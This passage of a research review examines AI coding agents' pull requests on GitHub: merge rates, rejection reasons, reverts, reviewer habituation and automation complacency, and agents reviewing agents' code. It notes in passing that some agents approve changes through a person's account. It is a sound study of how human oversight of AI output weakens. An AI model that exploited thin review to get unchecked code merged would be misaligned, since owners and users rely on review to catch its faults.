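Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests that Li and colleagues assembled from GitHub's public records. Five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened them in 116,211 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Researchers mostly use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. For these pull requests, AIDev also includes the reviews, comments and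 code changes.

Codex opened 65% of the curated pull requests and Claude Code just over 1%, so the overall average mostly reflects Codex. In an expanded version of the dataset, which runs through October 2025, Codex's share falls to half. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) warns that patterns in the pooled data can still differ from those within each agent.

AIDev identifies an agent's work from traces such as the account that opened the pull request, the name of the branch, or a line crediting the agent as co-author. These labels are mostly right. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests, which found that the agent had made substantive changes to the code in 88.9% of them.

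The available data lag behind today's agents, which are much stronger than those of early 2025. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) uses a version of AIDev that has grown to 2.7 million pull requests but ends in November 2025. Acceptance rates from these data don't reliably indicate what current agents can do, though they still show how projects handle agents' work.

### Acceptance rates by agent

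Published merge rates for the same agent differ widely, mainly because researchers count different pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports merged pull requests as a share of all pull requests, including those still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes open ones. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes only closed pull requests in projects with permissive licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them.

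| Author | Merged, of all pull requests | Merged, of closed ones | Merged, of closed ones with an outside review or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| People | – | 82.6% | – |

Excluding open pull requests raises Copilot's merge rate by 12 points, because more than a fifth of its pull requests were still open. Also excluding those without outside attention raises it by another 13 points and lowers Codex's by eight. The gap between the two agents shrinks from 31 points to 10, although neither agent's code has changed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) uses a different selection of data and ranks Claude Code first among the five agents.

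The way people launch each agent probably explains part of this. Copilot and Devin have their own GitHub accounts, as Russo (2026) explains in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, but a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of whoever started the agent. A developer who sees the code before opening a pull request can discard a bad attempt so that it never counts as a rejection, but when the agent opens the pull request, its failed attempts stay on the record.

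Many merges also look like developers accepting work they had just asked for. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which uses more recent data from 391 Java projects, reports a median time to merge of 0.6 hours for pull requests with agent support and 9.7 hours for the rest, even though those with agent support changed more code.

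### Tasks and projects

Acceptance also depends on the type of task. Pinna and colleagues found that projects accepted 84.0% of agents' pull requests for routine upkeep and 82.1% of those for documentation, but only 66.1% for new features, 66.0% for bug fixes and 55.4% for making code run faster. Agents may be better at documentation, or reviewers may be less strict about it.

An agent that writes a lot of documentation can therefore seem better than one that mostly fixes bugs. When Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same type of task, only six of 64 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and five of those six were for bug fixes. Projects accepted 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. For pull requests that added or changed tests, Devin's acceptance rate was slightly higher than Codex's.

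The receiving project matters at least as much. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to fix performance problems. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, and projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some projects don't take code from agents. Across 280 projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, Russo found that rejection varied more between projects for agents' pull requests than for people's.

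Differences between projects can reverse a comparison of overall merge rates. Suppose one project merges 95% of people's pull requests and 90% of agents', and a stricter project merges 60% of people's and 50% of agents'. If agents send 90% of their pull requests to the first project and people divide theirs equally, the agents' overall rate is 86% and the people's is 77.5%, even though people have the higher rate in each project.

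*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 349,156 pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from undisclosed agents, 78.9% of those from people and 76.3% of those from disclosed agents. Within the same repositories, however, agents' pull requests were merged less often than people's, whether or not the agent was disclosed. The undisclosed agents' work had gone to projects that also merged more of people's pull requests, 86.2% compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

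### Why projects reject agents' work

A rejection would be good evidence of a fault if reviewers usually rejected code for being wrong. To find out why they reject it, Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Two readers separately chose a main reason for each rejection from an existing list, adding categories where none fitted, and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

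Nobody had explained 67.9% of the rejections. Among the agents' pull requests, the most common stated reasons were that the project had chosen another solution (9.2%) and that the pull request had become inactive (7.5%). Most of the inactive ones came from Devin, which closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. Bugs or broken compatibility were the stated reason for only 1.1% of the rejections, about the same as for people's pull requests. One project owner labeled code "SLOP" and rejected it because an AI had written it.

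In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) studied bug fixes, which should give reviewers more technical reasons for rejection. The fixes came from the four agents other than Codex, and projects had rejected 46.41% of them. The researchers read 306 of the rejected fixes and could find no clear reason for 49.3%. Another 17.3% had been inactive for too long. In 7.5% of cases the agent itself had failed, sometimes before writing any code. Failing automated checks accounted for 6.9%, and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 5.6%. The categories leave room for judgement, since the two readers disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases and a third had to help resolve them.

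In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) blamed the agents more often. They left out pull requests that only bots had reviewed, and they counted failing checks as evidence against the agent even if no reviewer mentioned them. Of 353 rejections, they attributed 35.7% to a failure by the agent and 31.2% to the project's workflow, for example because the change duplicated another one. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Depending on how many of those were the agents' fault, agents could be to blame for anywhere from 36% to 69% of the rejections in this sample.

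A merge can overstate how well an agent did. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 7.7% of them, a reviewer had added code before merging. These count as successes for the agent, although a person had to finish the work. In another 7.7%, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments. A further 79.1% showed no sign of either, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody examined it closely.

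### What maintainers say when someone asks them to look

One way to separate these possibilities is to have experienced maintainers examine agents' code and say whether they would merge it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in a study published in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark uses automated tests to score an agent's solution to each issue.

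Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 of the original human solutions. Most of the models' pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each submission or asked for changes, and gave their main reason, without knowing whether a model or a person had written it.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to a maintainer but does not make the code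 incorrect.

METR does not treat this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and later ones may do better.

Almost a third of the human solutions, which had already passed one review, did not pass another. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult, and the projects' standards may have changed since the original merge. Still, whether a change is merged seems to depend partly on who reviews it, even when the reviewer reads it properly.

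### Reverts and fixes after the merge

Some faults only become visible after the merge, so Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, took the curated AIDev pull requests and 4,027 from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. For each, Kraishan found the file it changed most and searched that file's later history for messages announcing a revert.

By this measure, projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes, compared with 11.5% of humans' changes. Devin's rate was higher than the human rate, and the other three agents' rates were not statistically distinguishable from the human rate.

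*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired the original change. Candidates had to be labelled as fixes, edit at least one of the same files and merge within 30 days. A language model then judged whether each candidate fixed the original change, and a human check found it right in 90% of the cases it called a fix.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Fixed within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
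|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the lowest rate of reverts and the highest rate of fixes. This is possible because a team can fix a bug without reverting the whole change. Agents also make fixes easy, and 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that wrote the change. A low revert rate alone is therefore weak evidence that Codex makes fewer mistakes.

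The evidence comparing agents with people is stronger for fixes than for reverts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes by agents and people in the same repositories over the same months, and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's. The uncertainty range is wide (1.10 to 2.39), and the method found no later fix for most changes by either group.

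Kraishan's human pull requests came from 810 repositories, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 merged Codex changes came from other repositories, which may revert less in general. The search could also pick up a revert of someone else's change to the same file, and it would miss cases where a developer rewrote the code without reverting it. Even a genuine revert doesn't necessarily mean there was a bug. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main measure, partly because a redesign or other maintenance can produce the same signs.

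### Later edits

Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later edits to the most-changed file for every 100 lines in the original change. Claude Code had the lowest churn, Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, and Codex and Devin were close to it. Claude Code's churn was low partly because the measure divides the edits to one file by the size of the whole change, and its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

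Rahman and colleagues repeated the churn comparison on 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 repositories. After accounting for differences between repositories, they detected no difference in churn between any agent's pull requests and people's. They did not repeat the comparison of reverts.

They then tested how far such results depend on the method by measuring in 88 ways how long merged lines survived unchanged. Devin's results varied the most. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses indicated that developers changed Devin's code sooner than people's when every line counted as independent evidence. Only three did after accounting for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, so the result could depend on how heavily that pull request was weighted.

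Copilot's code lasted longer than people's in the same repositories. That may be because it was better, because nobody used it, or because nobody wanted to change it. Rahman and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of later edits fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original code.

### Duplicated code

Some problems cause no failure that would prompt a revert or a quick fix. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked for one such problem, new functions that do much the same thing as ones the project already has. If the existing function contains a bug, a developer may fix it there and never find the copy.

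Ordinary duplicate-finding tools compare text, so they miss functions that do the same job but are written differently. Huang and colleagues used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar functions getting similar lists. After excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed, they compared every new function in a pull request with every existing one and used the similarity of the closest match as the pull request's redundancy score.

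The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. The score measures similarity, so it does not mean that 29% of agents' code was redundant. A pull request that adds many functions also has more chances of a close match. All 617 pull requests came from one project, crewAI, because the calculation took too much computation to run on more. Results could differ in other projects.

Huang and colleagues used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments across a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' code were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's code, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less wary.

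That is possible, but the data cannot establish it. A reviewer might notice a duplicate and ask for its removal in a neutral tone, or see no point in getting angry with a machine. The program was also trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* restates the finding as a claim that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, which Huang and colleagues did not measure. Its advice to search the project for an equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function is still sensible.

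Reviewers sometimes point agents to existing code. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 comments on specific lines of agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the project outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since the method misses many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, and Farrag found no robust difference in this pattern between agents' and people's pull requests.

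### What a merge shows about correctness

A merge shows that someone with permission, or software acting for them, accepted the change. How strong the evidence is that the change is correct depends on how they reviewed it. If a maintainer who knew the project read the code and traced what it would do, the merge is good evidence, though METR's results suggest that another maintainer might have decided differently. If the developer who launched the agent merged its work two minutes later, the merge may add little evidence beyond the automated checks.

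Records from after the merge show only the faults that somebody has found. In the invented example of the inactive accounts, the program that deleted active customers passed its tests and its review. It would count as a success for the agent in a dataset like AIDev, with no revert or fix, until the first customer complained.

A change in the acceptance rate is also ambiguous. Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks. Devin may have improved, or its users may have learned which jobs to give it. The rate would also have risen if reviewers had become less careful.

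## Do people check less closely as agents' work accumulates?

Researchers have studied whether reviewers become less careful by following the same people for months and by comparing companies' reviews before and after they began using agents. They count approvals, comments and hours. Those counts need a baseline, because developers approved a lot of code without comment long before agents wrote any.

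### Silent approvals before agents

Reviewers often approve a change with only a click or "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large software projects had reviews without comments. Graphite's *prs merged after minimal review* reports that developers merged about 65% of pull requests with few comments or none from 2023 onwards.

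Gön and colleagues read a sample of the reviews and judged superficial ones to be 3.5 times as common among those without comments, though a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing. Developers were also more likely to add code after a silent approval, and in those cases the reviewer had not approved the final version. But developers did not reopen the related issues significantly more often, as they might have if silent approvals had let many more faults through. Doğan describes two older studies that did link low participation in review to more defects or issues later.

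A reviewer's silence in any single case is therefore weak evidence that they did not check closely. It is stronger evidence if the same reviewers stay silent more often over time.

### Pull requests that nobody else looked at

Some pull requests have no reviewer apart from their creator. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared the agent pull requests in AIDev with 174,567 that people had written in the same projects over the same period. They counted those that nobody other than the creator or an AI bot had reviewed or commented on.

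| Who opened the merged pull request | No review or comment from another person |
|---|---|
| A person, without an agent | 19.8% |
| A person, with an agent's help | 79.0% |
| An agent, through its own account | 1.7% |

The last two rows probably differ mainly because of how the measure classifies the developer who launched the agent, rather than because of the code. When an agent opens a pull request through its own account, the developer counts as another person, so a single comment from them counts as outside attention. When the pull request appears under the developer's name, the developer counts as its creator, so even their thorough reading of it isn't counted.

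The gap between 79.0% and 19.8% is harder to explain away, since people created the pull requests in both groups. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers mostly give agents easy jobs, but they did not check. They also found the least outside attention for creators who were new to a project, where one would expect the most. Among merged pull requests that people made with an agent's help, 87% had no outside review or comment if the creator had no earlier code in the project, compared with 61% for creators in the top half of contributors. These figures are a snapshot, so they cannot show whether anyone's scrutiny declined.

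### 400 reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes within individual reviewers over time. They studied the 400 people in AIDev who had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. These people made 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest.

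On GitHub, a review can end in an approval, a request for changes, or comments without a verdict. The approval rate is the share of reviews that end in approval, so a pull request that takes three reviews counts three times.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that ended in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
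| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The change is smaller when each reviewer's reviews are split into an earlier and a later half, with the approval rate rising from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

The median time from the creation of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time before a reviewer first looks at the pull request, so reviewers did not necessarily read more slowly.

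Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they meet it. In their view, reviewers who had good reasons to trust agents would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. These reviewers approved more often but also commented less.

The researchers collected 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests in the same projects to check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work in 30.7% of reviews and people's work in 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' work was about ten points higher, so general leniency cannot explain the rise for agents.

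However, this might be because developers learned to give agents the straightforward work and kept the difficult work for themselves. Approval would then rise for agents and fall for people even if reviewers had not changed. Yu and colleagues found that the typical agent pull request did not get smaller over the period, but size is a poor measure of difficulty, since changing one line of a payment system can take more thought than adding 200 lines of documentation.

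Another problem is that GitHub counts each round of comments as a separate review. Suppose a reviewer used to comment on an agent's pull request twice, with one comment each time, and then approve it. The approval rate is one in three, with 0.67 comments per review. The agent then improves and needs only one round of comments. The approval rate rises to one in two and comments fall to 0.5 per review, even though the reviewer reads every line as closely as before. Yu and colleagues emphasize that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a review without a verdict consists of comments, and an approval needs none, so the two measures would tend to move in opposite directions anyway.

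The study also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, since agents were improving throughout 2025. A statistical model for each reviewer suggested that experience mattered and the date hardly did. However, the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, and a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, so the data provided little evidence for separating the two effects. Of the four agents with enough data, only Copilot showed a statistically clear rise in approval (9.1 points).

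Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and that the rise in approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved. Their data show that experienced reviewers approved more and wrote less, but not that those reviewers missed more faults.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

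The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

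Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. So before the change, about 61% of the company's pull requests had no review with comments, which is close to the figures from Gön and colleagues and Graphite.

People at the company did more reviewing overall, even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it later handled about 310. Applying the percentages to these numbers shows that people went from commenting on about 39 to commenting on about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

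The typical reviewer commented on about three reviews a month both before and after, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had time for a certain amount of careful reviewing and approved the rest. If they had simply lost interest, the commented reviews should have fallen too. Part of the decline in human review also came from company policy, since late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

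He, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

The researchers point out that these measures are coarse. A revert share can stay flat while the number of reverts grows, and reverts per developer did grow, though more slowly than pull requests overall. Bug fixes per developer grew faster, to an estimated 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers did not have the company's issue records, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

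### More requests for changes at 718 firms

Evidence from a much larger group of companies points the other way. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Because firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

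Agents increased the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. But firms did not complete significantly more of the tasks in their trackers, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision.

Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, reports that the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from 13%, nearly doubling. Average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%, although pull requests did not get significantly larger. These figures come from the August 2026 version of the paper. A November revision extends the data to August 2026, according to Chris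 Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

Reviewers asked for more changes, so they had not stopped looking. The agents' code may have needed more repair, or the firms may have become stricter. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer from the study who said that new rules introduced after outages required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code.

The single-company study partly agrees with this. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers did not check agents' code less closely than other code, but human review became rarer across the whole company as the volume grew.

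Automated review was also much more common in one study than in the other. It reached about 84% of pull requests at the company, but Pipeline Mag reports that AI review tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests at the 718 firms. A firm without an automated reviewer has less reason to let people skip a review, regardless of how well such tools work.

People could also check more closely when agents first arrive, then less closely as people get used to them. An average over all the months after adoption would not show this change.

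### When it makes sense not to look

Reading less is not always a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a change contains a defect, *d* the chance that a careful reading finds a defect that is there, *L* the loss if the defect reaches users, and *c* the cost of the reading. On average, a reading prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so skipping it saves money if

*p* × *d* × *L* < *c*.

Suppose a defect costs $2,000, a careful reading finds 60% of defects, and each reading takes $30 of the reviewer's time. If 5% of changes have a defect, each reading prevents an average loss of $60 and is worth doing. If the agent improves and only 2% of changes have a defect, each reading prevents an average loss of $24 and costs more than it saves. The reviewer should stop doing careful readings once the defect rate falls below 2.5%.

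This weakens the argument Yu and colleagues use to distinguish trust from habit. They expect a reviewer with well-founded trust to keep inspecting just as thoroughly, but according to the calculation, that reviewer should inspect less as the agent improves, and would probably leave fewer comments.

A better test is to look at which changes people stop reading. If a defect in the payment system would cost $50,000, reading a change to that system prevents an average loss of $600 even at the 2% defect rate. A sensible reviewer would therefore keep reading such changes and skip only the small ones, while someone approving out of habit would skip both. Overall counts of approvals and comments don't distinguish between these two reviewers.

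The chance of finding a defect may also fall as agents improve. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing programs for economic statistics. The agents removed almost all the loud failures, in which a program does not run or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it runs and gives a wrong number.

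Suppose 100 chatbot programs include 20 loud failures and 20 silent ones, and a quick check finds every loud failure and 30% of the silent ones. The check finds 26 of the 40 failures, or 65%. An agent's 100 programs would have about ten failures, all silent, and the same check would find three of them, or 30%. A quick check is less worthwhile for the agent's programs because they have fewer failures and those failures are harder to find, although a wrong number that looks right may do more damage than a program that doesn't run.

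The calculation also assumes that the reviewer bears the loss from a missed error. Checking takes 15 minutes of the reviewer's time, but the loss may fall on customers or on a colleague who is on call at night. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for the reviewer even when it leaves others worse off.

### How reviewers lose track of the defect rate

A reviewer needs to know *p* to use the formula, and learns it mainly by reading the agent's changes. A reviewer who stops reading them gets new evidence only when a fault causes a visible problem and somebody traces it back to the agent's change.

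Suppose the reviewer stopped reading changes when 2% had defects, and the rate later rises to 10% because the team starts giving the agent harder jobs. Reading is now worth $120 a change, but the reviewer doesn't know that and keeps skipping. Even reading one change in ten would eventually warn them. Over 200 changes, they would read 20 and have about a 71% chance of finding at least one defect. At the old rate, the chance would have been about 21%, so finding one defect would not prove that the rate had risen.

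A reviewer who trusts a bad agent too much stops collecting the evidence that would change their mind. Too much suspicion of a good agent corrects itself, because the reviewer keeps reading its changes, finds little wrong with them and can relax.

Reviewers who start reading less carefully can mistake the defects they miss for evidence that the agent has become more trustworthy. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes have defects, and that rate stays the same. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of them finds four in every 100 changes. If the same reviewer gets tired and starts skimming, catching only 20%, they find one. The agent now seems four times as reliable, which gives the reviewer a reason to skim even more.

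### An invented example: better code, more faults

A team can also release more defects even as its agents improve and its reviewers work as hard as before. Suppose a team handles 100 changes a month, and 10% of them have a defect. The reviewers read every change carefully and catch 60% of the defects.

The team then adopts agents that halve the defect rate to 5% of changes, but it now handles 300 changes a month. If the reviewers still have time to read only 100 carefully and pick them at random, those 100 contain about five of the 15 defects, and the reviewers catch about three.

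| | Before agents | With agents, all changes read | With agents, 100 changes read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Changes with a defect | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Defects caught | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Defects released | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Defects released per 100 changes | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Even if the reviewers read everything, the team would release six defects a month instead of the earlier four, because volume has grown faster than quality. Since the reviewers' time is fixed, the team releases 12. To get back to four, the reviewers would have to catch 11 of the 15 defects, a higher share than they caught when they were reading every change.

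The last row affects how to interpret the company study. The share of changes with a defect that reaches users is the same in the first and last columns, so a team that tracked the share of changes it reverted might see a flat line while the number of faults in its product tripled. The company's flat revert share is therefore compatible with a large rise in faults, or with no rise if the agents' changes were much better or the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for.

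Twelve defects a month may be acceptable, since the team has also released three times as many improvements, but that depends on what the defects do. The team might reasonably accept twelve misaligned buttons in return for 200 extra changes, but perhaps not one deletion of active customers' accounts.

### Trust, workload or habit?

Greater trust may be justified, since agents improved during these studies and nobody has found a jump in reverts. But Voss, in *The Merge Is the Signature*, cites a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, in which 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Voss also cites a Stack Overflow survey in which the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output had fallen to 29%, from 40% in earlier years. These surveys do not rule out trust, because people can distrust AI in general and still rely on an agent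 they know. The near doubling of requested changes at the 718 firms is harder to reconcile with the idea that reviewers everywhere relaxed because the code had improved.

Workload is the best-supported explanation, mainly because of the company study, where the number of commented reviews per person held steady while everything else increased. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) also suggests that later stages of the work don't keep pace. Among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, three generations of AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. The longer waits in the study of 400 reviewers are also consistent with a growing backlog. If workload were the only cause, though, reviewers would have checked people's pull requests less closely too, but their approval rate for those fell.

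Habit is the explanation that researchers have tested in experiments the longest. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people supervising an automated system stop monitoring it closely. In one experiment from the 1990s, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in if it missed a fault. Participants whose system had been consistently reliable overlooked more of its failures than those whose system's reliability had varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, participants caught the failures easily.

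Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not cure it. Habit and workload are therefore hard to treat as competing explanations. A reviewer who gets one pull request a day from an agent might keep reading them properly for years, while one who gets 20 is more likely to become complacent, both because the agents have a good record and because the other requests compete for attention. He, Agarwal and colleagues draw on the same tradition in warning that people come to rely too much on automation when they cannot keep up with what they supervise.

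The experimenters in the aircraft studies created the engine faults themselves, so they knew exactly how many each participant had missed. Studies of code review lack this advantage. Nobody has a list of the faults in the pull requests that the 400 reviewers approved.

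## How much does a second agent catch when it reviews the first?

Researchers can test review agents against known faults by giving them old code changes whose bugs somebody later found and fixed. In one such test in 2026, the best agent caught 72% of the bugs. In another test, which used agents' own code and gave the review agents a different job, they could barely tell faulty code from correct code.

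### How a review agent works

A review agent typically receives a pull request's title, description and changed lines, and can open the rest of the project's code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded the steps ten models took while reviewing. The agents usually began by looking at the change and the project's history. Reading files and searching for related code then took up 75% of their steps. Only 8% of the steps ran any code, so the agents mostly judged what a program would do by reading it.

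Running the code sometimes revealed more. While reviewing a change to a video downloader, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and found that the code could get video IDs from only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

The reviewing agent finishes by listing the problems it found, usually with the most serious first. In everyday use, the problems appear as comments on the pull request, often beside the relevant lines. Many review agents leave approval to a person, though Meta lets an automated system approve some changes, and some agents approve changes through a person's account.

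### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in the curated part of AIDev and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the rest, agents alone reviewed 59%, people and agents both reviewed 31%, and people alone reviewed 10%. People therefore left a recorded review on only 16% of all the pull requests. Some of the others may have had a silent approval, which the study counts as no review.

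Many of the comments people did leave were not about the code. About 28% were instructions to an agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", and another 7% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism, but also "LGTM" and "thanks".

In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's, so they were not ignoring agents' work in particular. Their comments differed more. Instructions to agents made up 26% of people's comments on agents' work and 2% of their comments on other people's work.

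A more recent survey suggests that agents often check agents' work inside companies too. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...*, reported that 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey, by the publisher LeadDev, had 377 respondents and was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool. But 82% also said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so many of these organisations seem to use both kinds of review. Only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, so most could not easily tell how well either kind worked.

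### Merge rates after agent-only review

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues studied agents' pull requests that reviewers had commented on without giving a verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from review agents and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people.

The merge rate does not measure how many defects the review agents caught. It falls when an agent finds a serious bug and the developer abandons the change, and rises when the agent misses the bug and the developer merges the change. The lack of human comments may also mean nobody at the project was interested in the change. Twenty per cent of the pull requests with agent-only review were still open, compared with 10% of those with human-only review. Leaving out the open ones raises the merge rates to 56% for agent-only review and 76% for human-only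 review.

Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that noisy comments contributed to the low merge rate. They examined the 98 pull requests that developers closed without merging after agent-only review, and used keywords to count comments about serious matters such as crashes, security and performance. In 60% of these pull requests, such comments made up 30% or less of the total. But this method could count a comment such as "this returns the wrong total" as noise. The most frequent "review agent" in this group was GitHub's security scanner, which is not a general reviewer. They also did not score the comments on merged pull requests, and those comments may have been just as noisy.

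### How developers respond to the comments

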